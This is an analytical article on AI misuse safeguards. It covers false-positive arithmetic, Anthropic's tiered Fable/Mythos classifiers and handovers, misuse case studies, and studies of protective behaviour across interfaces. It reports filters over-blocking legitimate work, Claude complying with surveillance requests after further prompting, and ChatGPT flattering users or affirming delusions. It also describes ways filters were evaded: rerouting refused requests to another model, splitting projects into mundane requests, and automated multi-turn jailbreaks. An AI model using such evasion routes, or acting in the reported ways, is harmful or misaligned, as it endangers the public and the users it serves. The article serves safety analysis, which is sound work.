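Tarn blocks 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. Catching every harmful request would only lower this to 50, while reducing false positives would lower it much more. Sharma and colleagues measured extra refusals amounting to 0.38% of traffic. If all of these were mistakes, a filter like theirs would block 400 harmless requests for each harmful one at the same base rate.

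Now Tarn adds filters for nineteen more topics, each with the same error rates. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the share of harmless requests that at least one of them blocks is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{20} \approx 0.00995.$$

That is almost one in 100 harmless requests, compared with the one in 2,000 that a single filter blocked. The benefit to Tarn depends on how common misuse is in the added topics.

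| Tarn's filters (invented numbers) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless per harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One topic | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
| Twenty topics, all with equally common misuse | 1,900 | 99,500 | 52 |
| Twenty topics, misuse a tenth as common in the added ones | 276 | 99,500 | 361 |
| Twenty topics, no misuse in the added ones | 95 | 99,500 | 1,047 |

The ratio worsens when the developer adds topics in which misuse is rarer, not simply because there are more filters. This is likely if the developer started with the most obvious topics. The total number of blocked customers rises whichever topics are added. Real filters would probably overlap (a question about explosives might also set off a chemistry filter), so the true total would be somewhat lower than 99,500.

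### Why severity favours a short list

Whether 53 wrongly blocked requests are too many depends on what the filter prevents. If $H$ is the average harm prevented by stopping one harmful request and $c$ is the average harm done by wrongly stopping a harmless one, the filter is worth having when $H$ is more than 53 times $c$. For biological weapons, even a tiny chance of preventing an attack would be enough. For fake product reviews, it's much less obvious that the filter is worth having, since 53 people would lose an answer to prevent one bad review. Where misuse is a tenth as common, $H$ would have to be more than about 526 times $c$.

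This is the main reason for strict filters on a few topics. But it assumes that wrongly blocking any request does equal harm, which isn't true. Blocking a vaccine researcher may do much more damage than blocking a student's homework question, and biology filters tend to block the researcher.

Anthropic made a similar argument based on proportionality. Its policy required safeguards that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a stricter reading under which it would have to guard against every path or stop every attempt. The policy called for proportional measures, and Anthropic argued that the drawbacks of extreme restrictions would outweigh their benefits and that such restrictions could take effort away from other work on risk.

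Proportionality requires some estimate of the risks, but Anthropic also writes that nobody can currently quantify them with confidence, so developers have to rely on expert judgement. That seems good enough for ranking biological weapons above fake reviews, but it is less reliable for deciding which unusual routes to a biological weapon a developer can leave out of its safeguards.

Anthropic also argues that a filter limited to a short list of topics gets in few people's way, so few people have a reason to break it. If the filter also blocked romance novels and security homework, many harmless users would look for a jailbreak, and a terrorist could use whatever those users found. Anthropic lets users with a legitimate need apply for an exemption, which removes another reason to attack the filter.

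Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy v3* notes that some other companies have built classifiers for biological weapons much like Anthropic's. But outsiders can find it hard to tell a narrow filter from a bad one. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that xAI's model didn't refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, although the company said it had filters for chemical weapons. It calls xAI's claims dubious, but allows that the filters might be narrow on purpose and still effective. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true without xAI's list of what it meant to block.

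### The argument from unpredictable misuse

The case against relying on named topics runs as follows.

1. Nobody can list every harmful use of a general-purpose model in advance.
2. Requests that look harmless can add up to a harmful project.
3. A filter misses whatever is not on its list.
4. So protection has to be general, and not tied to named topics.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, provides real cases for testing this. It describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers without permission.

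The people involved used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, a distillation campaign, involved the more heavily guarded Fable or Mythos-class models. That is a mildly encouraging sign for the stronger safeguards, but there were also fewer chances to misuse these models, because Fable 5 launched only partway through the period and the general public has no access to Mythos 5.

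### Most of the misuse was foreseeable in kind

Almost anyone listing the dangers of AI would have included cyber attacks, propaganda, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic describes the cyber attacks as familiar ones involving stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. AI changed their speed and cost. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so its more typical cases are probably even more familiar.

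A developer can foresee a misuse and prohibit it before building a dedicated filter for it, as happened with conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited weapons development, and its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Anthropic has since launched dedicated classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

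The details were harder to predict. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio also hired real people to make video calls, so that users would believe everyone on the apps was human. Romance fraud is an old crime, but this version would have been hard to foresee. It would also have been hard to foresee an AI company secretly passing its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as its own, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did.

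Anthropic's forecast about biology was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about who would misuse its models. It built its classifiers to stop novices, but the five biology cases it published in September involve working scientists, some with state support. The classifiers may have deterred novices, or very few may have been trying. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant harm, so "misuse" here partly means getting around its regional restrictions to do research with dangerous applications.

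These cases are a selective sample, because Anthropic can only report the misuse it found, and nobody looks for misuse they haven't thought of. The cases therefore can't show that unforeseen misuse is rare, but they do show that a good deal of serious misuse falls into categories a developer could have listed in advance.

Defenders of short lists can reply that a developer only needs to foresee the catastrophes. A short list works well for nuclear or biological weapons, which governments have worried about for decades, but it offers no protection against a new kind of catastrophe.

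### Harmless-looking requests need a different kind of safeguard

People can hide a harmful project by splitting it into requests that each seem "individually mundane", as Anthropic puts it. This does little to support longer lists of topics, because a filter for twenty topics will let an innocent-looking request through just as a filter for one topic does. To catch the project, a safeguard would have to look at more of what the person is doing, such as the whole conversation, the account's history or several linked accounts.

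In 2025 Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker could get significant help by asking about seemingly benign topics, because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts. Anthropic gives no measurement for this particular threat.

More context wouldn't always help to identify misuse. It did with the dating apps, whose instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. No single exchange revealed the scam, but it was clear from the whole network. In one of the biology cases, though, a scientist wanted to find out which genes help a family of viruses evade the immune system. Anthropic points out that the answer would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for strengthening one. Somebody who read every message could still be unsure what the research was for.

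### What the biology filter let through

Biology is the best test of whether a filter misses what isn't on its list, because it was the only one of the seven areas that Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers targeted. Anthropic concludes that the classifiers worked in two of the five cases and describes the other three as research that is valuable to both beneficial and malicious users.

In the case that first drew Anthropic's attention, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application proposing changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. The platform's developer responded by sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude still helped edit later write-ups of the same research, which described the changes to the virus as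 losses of function.

In the other case that Anthropic counts as a success, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about making bird flu better adapted to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models would have blocked this, so all the work took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical.

The classifiers didn't block the remaining cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, with a focus on weakening the virus. Two other researchers used Claude to design new toxins and venom compounds, mostly for medical purposes, and the classifier allowed nearly all of it. Anthropic says this was intended, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons and these were experts working on new compounds.

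A filter's label can therefore be misleading. Claude's "biological weapons filter" covered only what was on its written list, which was much narrower than the label. A customer who heard the label might have expected the filter to stop the five projects, since they were all about dangerous biology. To stop them, Anthropic would have had to widen the list within biology, rather than add other topics, and accept more false positives among scientists.

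Filters also catch some things that aren't on their lists. The ASL-3 classifiers blocked almost two thirds of the questions in WMDP, a benchmark that leaves out questions directly related to the threat. But a developer can't rely on this accidental coverage, because it is likely to lose some of it each time it retrains the classifier to reduce false positives.

Attackers also react to a filter by switching models. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Whether the filter succeeded depends on how good the substitute is. The bird flu researcher ended up with a much weaker model, but the models Zhipu's employees switched to included the best one from a rival of Anthropic.

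### Monitoring broadly and blocking narrowly

Even if all three premises are true, "protection has to be general" could mean either that a developer must block suspicious requests on every subject, or that it must watch for misuse on every subject but block suspicious requests on only a few.

Refusal training already blocks some requests across subjects, but unevenly. In the surveillance cases, Claude declined several of the worst requests. But Anthropic reports that in one case it refused and then gave in after further prompting, and in another it complied across many sessions. Strict classifiers on every subject would be more consistent, but they would have the drawback implied by Tarn's arithmetic.

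False alarms do less harm under monitoring because they don't stop anybody's work. If Tarn's twenty filters only flagged requests for review, Tarn would have to give some attention to the 99,500 harmless ones, and its customers would lose some privacy. Reading them at two minutes each would take people about 3,300 hours, so software would have to do most of the sorting.

Real classifiers already use a version of this idea, screening broadly first and then checking what they flag more closely. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which uses little compute, sent about 5.5% of traffic on for a closer check, and the system refused only about one in 110 of those exchanges. OpenAI has built a system for biology in which the first stage checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a second check that uses more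 compute follows. Both designs can flag broadly at the first stage because being flagged there has no consequences for the user.

Offline monitoring can cover even more. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. A list of forbidden requests would not have identified these projects as well, but people still had to judge which were worrying.

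Monitoring is weak because it usually works after the model has answered. The poxvirus application took about an hour. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system was already running without Claude. The platform behind the mosquito-borne virus project was back within days of its ban, and it had used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. So monitoring suits harms that take weeks of help through a service where the developer keeps records. When one conversation could do serious damage, the developer has to block the answer beforehand.

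Anthropic has concluded that classifiers alone can't prevent misuse of advanced biological capabilities, because they can't reliably identify an expert's intent. It now argues that the only safe way to offer the strongest of these capabilities is through trusted access, with checks on users' identities and enough stored data to detect misuse. It has also launched Claude Fable 5 with filters on a much wider range of biology than the ASL-3 classifiers covered, so more legitimate researchers will need exemptions.

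## Selling one model with different safeguards to different users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same weights, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and runs behind classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 runs without some of those classifiers, and only customers Anthropic has vetted can use it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both, reports a test that suggests why the company didn't sell the unfiltered version to everyone. Models tried to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable Claude model on general sale. Anthropic had limited an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of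 organisations that defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. By June it judged its filters strong enough for a general release.

### The topics behind the filters

Fable 5 kept Anthropic's older classifiers for biological and chemical weapons and added new ones for four subjects:

- Cybersecurity, including exploits (code that takes advantage of a security hole), other stages of an attack such as scouting a network, and ambiguous work such as searching for vulnerabilities.
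- Biology and chemistry, where the filter caught most requests of any kind.
- Distillation of Claude by rival developers.
- Frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips.

The biology filter was much broader than its predecessor. Anthropic said at launch that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. It had begun to worry about well-funded groups doing risky research, and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies. Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

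The filters also block many requests that Anthropic expects to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Someone who slightly tricks the classifiers reaches only the harmless requests in the margin, and has to do a lot more to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

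### What happens to a flagged request

For cybersecurity, Fable 5 uses the two-stage design from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. What the customer sees next depends on the surface.

In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged request, and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. By default, the API instead returns a refusal with a category for the reason. A developer can write code that sends the request to another model, or opt in to having Anthropic's server do it. In some other Claude interfaces, the hand-over is automatic and the customer can't change it.

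So a question about a computer worm might get a decent answer in the app and an error message in third-party software. This difference affected Anthropic's benchmark results for a later version, Fable 5.1. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. On the other benchmarks, an Opus model usually took over when they intervened and could still earn points.

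Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions. This isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the earlier classifiers refused, because a session can contain many requests. Both figures are averages, and rates differ widely between users. A virologist might have had requests handed over in nearly every session.

Handing a request to Opus 4.8 limits the help an attacker can get but doesn't necessarily end it. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests, which fits the Firefox result but is too strong for easier work. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known vulnerability from a rough description, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 78.1% of tasks and Mythos 5 in 83.8%. Opus 4.8 also has its own, weaker cyber safeguards. Anthropic claims only that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, which they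 could already use.

That claim depends on how hard the filters are to get past. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and rewind the conversation when blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. However, the contestants attacked a near copy of the filters on Opus 4.8 and couldn't automate their attacks through the API.

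The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made more progress. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. Anthropic expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them when someone publishes a jailbreak that works on everything.

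### A safeguard that users couldn't see

The safeguard on frontier AI development originally worked differently from the others. According to the first version of Anthropic's description, which the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling users. It might alter the prompt, use steering vectors (which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or use a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

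Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the companies most willing to ignore the terms would benefit most.

Willison believed that this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. One possible argument for secrecy is that a visible block shows a rival which requests to disguise. But an honest engineer who gets worse code can't tell whether the safeguard or the model's ordinary limits caused it, and so can't report a false positive. Customers whom the safeguard never affected also had reason to wonder whether it had caused their bad answers.

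On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic updated its description of the safeguard. The safeguard now triggers a handover to an Opus model, as the others do.

Anthropic later built some of this protection into the weights. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, while training the 5.2 versions released in November, Anthropic limited gains in skills such as optimising the code that runs on AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. The 5.2 versions perform about as well on these skills as Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model. Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, the limit also applies to vetted customers, and Anthropic can't lift it for a trusted laboratory by switching off a classifier.

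### Three days on sale, then a suspension

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both configurations. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the directive required Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

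The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic tested other models on the same problems, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got no further than the safety margin.

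Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The test of other models is still a good argument, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it yields only what a much weaker model provides without one. But the test doesn't prove that the same jailbreak would have failed on harder targets.

The order also covered Mythos 5, although the Amazon report was about getting past Fable's filters. The vetted defenders lost their access because of a weakness in safeguards that Anthropic had lifted for them. On June 26 the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It ended the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day and was due to return to cloud resellers later.

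Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed nothing new, the classifier inconvenienced ordinary programmers for little direct security benefit. It may still have been worthwhile for Anthropic, since it helped get the model back on sale.

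Anthropic argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on added capability.

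### Complaints about over-blocking and what Anthropic changed

Much legitimate security work looks like an attack. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and researchers often write an exploit to prove that a bug is real. Fable 5's filters couldn't easily allow this work. Alice, one of the outside groups that tested the filters, found that they blocked borderline requests inconsistently, which may be more annoying than a strict rule.

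Anthropic conceded much of this at launch, acknowledging that the filters were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. It said the alternative was to delay the model for everybody. For dual-use security work it recommended Opus 4.8, with fewer restrictions for customers who had passed its vetting, but this did not give those who wanted the new model's abilities a way to use them for that work.

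The biology filter changed first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85% in tests across its products. People asking about lab results or symptoms gained most. A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave the same 85% figure for something narrower, the fall in triggers for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Research and development in the life sciences still went to Opus.

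Version 5.1, released in September, also allowed Fable to search for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still went to Opus. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber filters per session. Part of that reduction came from allowing vulnerability searches, and part may have come from undoing the extra false positives caused by the July classifier, if Anthropic included that classifier in its baseline.

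The 5.2 versions followed on November 9. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

| Version | Flagged cyber requests go to | Flagged biology requests go to | How often the filters intervene, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Less than 5% of sessions |
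| Fable 5.1 (September) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions than Fable 5's previous filters |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Two successive falls of 60% would leave

$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16,$$

or 16% of the original cyber interventions. The real figure could be quite different, because the first fall was for Claude Code and the second was across three products. Both numbers are also relative, so they don't reveal how often a working security engineer gets interrupted. And Anthropic still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, although it has since released two stronger Opus models.

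### Who gets Mythos, and what replaces the filters

The first users of Mythos 5 were the members of Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the programme began with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, security and financial firms, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic consulted the US government as it expanded access.

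The developer lifts only the safeguards that get in the way of the customer's work. Glasswing partners got the model without its cyber safeguards. A planned biology programme would give researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. A drug company's chemist couldn't use that exemption to write ransomware, and neither could a thief who stole the chemist's password.

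By September Anthropic had organised this into two programmes. The Cyber Verification Program had so far offered Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work and was due to add Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply to either and describes both as recently expanded.

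Vetting provides some of the protection that the missing classifier would have given. As with its earlier classifier exemptions, Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate and can keep its access secure. Monitoring provides more of that protection, since Anthropic can look for suspicious patterns across many requests and withdraw access.

A product can also restrict what people do with the model, which makes it less important to know who they are. Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities, watches for changes and tracks whether problems get fixed. Customers get many of the defensive benefits without open-ended access to a model that writes exploits.

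### How OpenAI separates its users

OpenAI has a similar system but doesn't divide its users by product name. Its programme for vetted security users is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In June, Axios reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities first. OpenAI plans to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

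Anthropic's two configurations differ mainly in which classifiers run, so moving a customer from one to the other mostly means changing settings. OpenAI trained some of the stricter treatment of risky accounts into Astra, so the company can't adjust that part by changing a threshold. This difference matters to testers, because testing Astra from one type of account doesn't establish how it treats another.

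### Why monitoring needs stored data

When Anthropic launched the two models, it also began requiring 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic through cloud resellers. Offline monitoring can't cover customers whose data Anthropic doesn't store, so the company ruled out zero data retention for these models.

Anthropic wanted the data to find attacks spread over many requests, study new jailbreaks and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The rule closed a gap, because the platform behind the mosquito-borne virus project had used a zero-retention service. Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* says that these policies "follow the model."

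Many businesses didn't want a supplier holding their prompts, which may contain client records or unreleased code. Within three months, Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls the change significant for companies under strict privacy rules, and notes that OpenAI had announced its own system in August. That system, Private Safety Processing, is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

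That headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default, as The Stack predicted. Eligible customers can now use Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, while Anthropic introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, customers keep the data in cloud storage they control, and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs there. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. In November, the system was in private beta with customers including Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe.

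Until they adopt it, customers with temporary exemptions are outside offline monitoring again. Anthropic's classifiers still check all of their traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw an exemption, but it can't review a flagged account's past activity.

Customer-held storage should fix most of this, but it probably has two weaknesses. A campaign that uses accounts at several companies may be harder to detect if each customer's data is stored separately. And a customer that is itself misusing the model would be doing the human review of its own activity, so detecting the misuse would depend heavily on the automated review.

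Anthropic also applied a safeguard against distillation to only some accounts at first. Under Fable 5.1, new API accounts could not edit the earlier context of a conversation and still keep the record of Claude's reasoning, but existing accounts could. With version 5.2, Anthropic applied the restriction to every API account.

### Whether the tiers favour defenders

A bank's security team and a criminal gang might both ask for a working exploit for the same bug. A developer that applies the same safeguards to all users has to help both or refuse both. With different safeguards for different users, it can help the bank and refuse the gang, but only if it can tell them apart.

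Defenders seem to benefit from access to Mythos 5.2. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic's customers that it found roughly twice as much as version 5.1 in scans of Firefox. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards 81.3%. That is a difference of about 150 bugs, though the models may have read about some of the vulnerabilities in training. The advantage is useful but not enormous, so a defender who can't get Mythos isn't helpless. The June results suggest a much bigger difference in writing exploits.

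Vetting establishes who someone is more easily than what they intend. The scientists in Anthropic's September cases had real qualifications and, in some cases, state support. Several of them might well have passed a check of their employers and publications if they had applied from a country where Anthropic sells access. Anthropic can compensate by monitoring what vetted users do, though it has admitted that even full transcripts of experts' conversations can be ambiguous.

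Anyone who steals a vetted customer's password or API key can also use the less guarded model until somebody notices. Contractors have already used a misappropriated API key, and according to a headline on the news site VKTR, an unauthorised group accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

The risk grows with the number of customers. Suppose that each vetted organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, and that these events are independent. Both assumptions are invented. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one loss in a year is

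$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

With 200 participants, roughly the size Glasswing was approaching in June, the estimated chance of at least one leak is about 0.87. A developer that widens its programme should therefore expect some access to leak and plan to detect leaks quickly. A stolen key is easier to deal with than stolen weights, because Anthropic can cancel the key and, if it has kept the usage data, see what the thief did.

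Tiers hardly affect the separate problem of weight theft, because a thief would get the same weights even if Anthropic sold only Fable. Anthropic wrote that a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities.

The remaining problem is that some people who would pass the vetting can't get access. A freelance researcher may have no organisation to apply through. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A European hospital's security team, however good its credentials, had to use Fable with its filters or Opus. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to admit international partners, so the decision isn't entirely Anthropic's.

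## Whether protections carry over from one interface to another

Anthropic intends Fable and Mythos to respond differently to the same request. A model's protective behaviour can also change between interfaces without any announcement, and possibly without the developer knowing. Refusals and similar behaviours come largely from training, so they should appear in every interface that runs the same weights. Several groups of researchers have tested this by sending identical messages to chatbots through different interfaces and comparing the answers.

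Some of these tests measure how a chatbot treats a user in trouble or handles sensitive subjects, and others measure only flattery or accuracy. None was designed to compare weapons classifiers across interfaces, the comparison that would matter most for catastrophic misuse.

### One distress story, typed and spoken

In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a story of about 120 words in which the speaker quarrels with someone over a borrowed perfume, falls down the stairs after a push and gets a bump on the forehead. They left open how bad the injury is. In July 2026 they gave the story to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, 30 times on each of three surfaces: as speech in the app's voice mode, as speech through the API, and as text typed into the app.

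Two of the researchers then checked each answer for several kinds of protective behaviour, including explicit advice to get medical care and a question about the user's present state, such as whether they were safe or hurt. The medical advice belonged in the answer because British clinical guidance recommends urging anyone with concerns after a head injury to seek medical advice at once.

| Answers out of 30 | Medical advice: API | Medical advice: typed | Medical advice: voice | Safety question: API | Safety question: typed | Safety question: voice |
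|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini | 30 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT | 30 | 30 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Grok | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The drop in medical advice in spoken answers is hard to dismiss for Grok and GPT. Claude and Gemini each omitted the advice in five of 60 answers, all of them spoken. If typed and spoken answers were equally likely to omit it, all five would be spoken about 2.6% of the time. Each result is suggestive on its own, and both models showed the same pattern.

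Length alone doesn't seem to explain the missing advice, even if voice modes keep answers short because people don't want to listen to long ones. Typed answers from Claude, Gemini and Grok were about three to nine times as long as spoken ones. But GPT's answers were nearly the same length either way (a median of 113 words by voice and 118 typed), and it still left out the advice nine times. Gemini's API answers were as short as its voice answers and always included the advice.

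None of the 120 API answers included the safety question. Lee and colleagues added no system prompt, and the apps presumably have their own, so the question may come from instructions that exist only in the apps. They didn't test this explanation. If it's right, a charity that builds a helpline on one of these APIs would have to write the instruction itself.

The API column is harder to interpret than the other two. Gemini, GPT and Grok ran different model versions there than in the app, so differences between their API and app answers could come from the model or the interface. Claude's API doesn't accept sound, so Claude got a transcript with measurements of pitch and pace. Eight of GPT's API answers hit a length limit, which could have cut off a closing question. The typed and voice answers came from the same named models and are safer to compare, although the researchers collected GPT's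 through Work, a task-oriented interface, rather than the ordinary chat.

The bigger limitation is that the findings come from one story, and another might give different results. For example, a user with an obviously broken arm might be told about the hospital every time. More protective behaviour also isn't always better. The coders counted advice to avoid the other person as protective, but that advice could be wise or presumptuous depending on who the person is.

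### Referrals to help in long conversations

A single message can't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. The conversations began with 14 opening messages about conspiracies, symptoms of psychosis or mania, and home-made scientific theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. For the chat app, research assistants pasted Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand, and they graded every reply.

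ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API. The API version also showed nearly twice as much of the behaviour the researchers counted as negative, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. OpenAI's documentation presented these API versions as a way to evaluate the models behind the chat app. Anyone who relied on them for this would have badly underestimated how often the app referred users to outside help.

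A ratio like 40 is unstable because it becomes huge whenever the smaller number is close to zero, and each version had only 14 conversations. The two human graders also agreed only moderately. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction, with slightly worse behaviour in the app. The broader finding is that behaviour can differ a lot between interfaces, but the figure of 40 probably applies only to one model in one month.

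A researcher who tests an app in one month and its API in another could easily mistake an update for a difference between the two interfaces. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with August results from an earlier benchmark that used the same endpoint (the address to which programs send their requests). In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour, but by October the proportions had reversed.

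### Refusals on sensitive subjects

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues came closest to testing refusals in *Dual Standards* (2026). In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the website. The statements covered religion, politics, sexuality, hate and subjects such as drugs and violence. Judges then decided which answer in each pair was more restrained.

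| Share of statements | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |
| Two human judges | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive than the APIs, but the human judgements support a much weaker claim. The two judges, both co-authors of the study, saw no difference in strictness for 90 of the 100 statements with Gemini and 96 with ChatGPT, and a margin of two statements could be chance. A separate classifier that rated each answer on its own found Gemini stricter through the API. Much of the disagreement concerned answers that gave the information but added warnings, which one judge may treat as moderation and another as ordinary tact.

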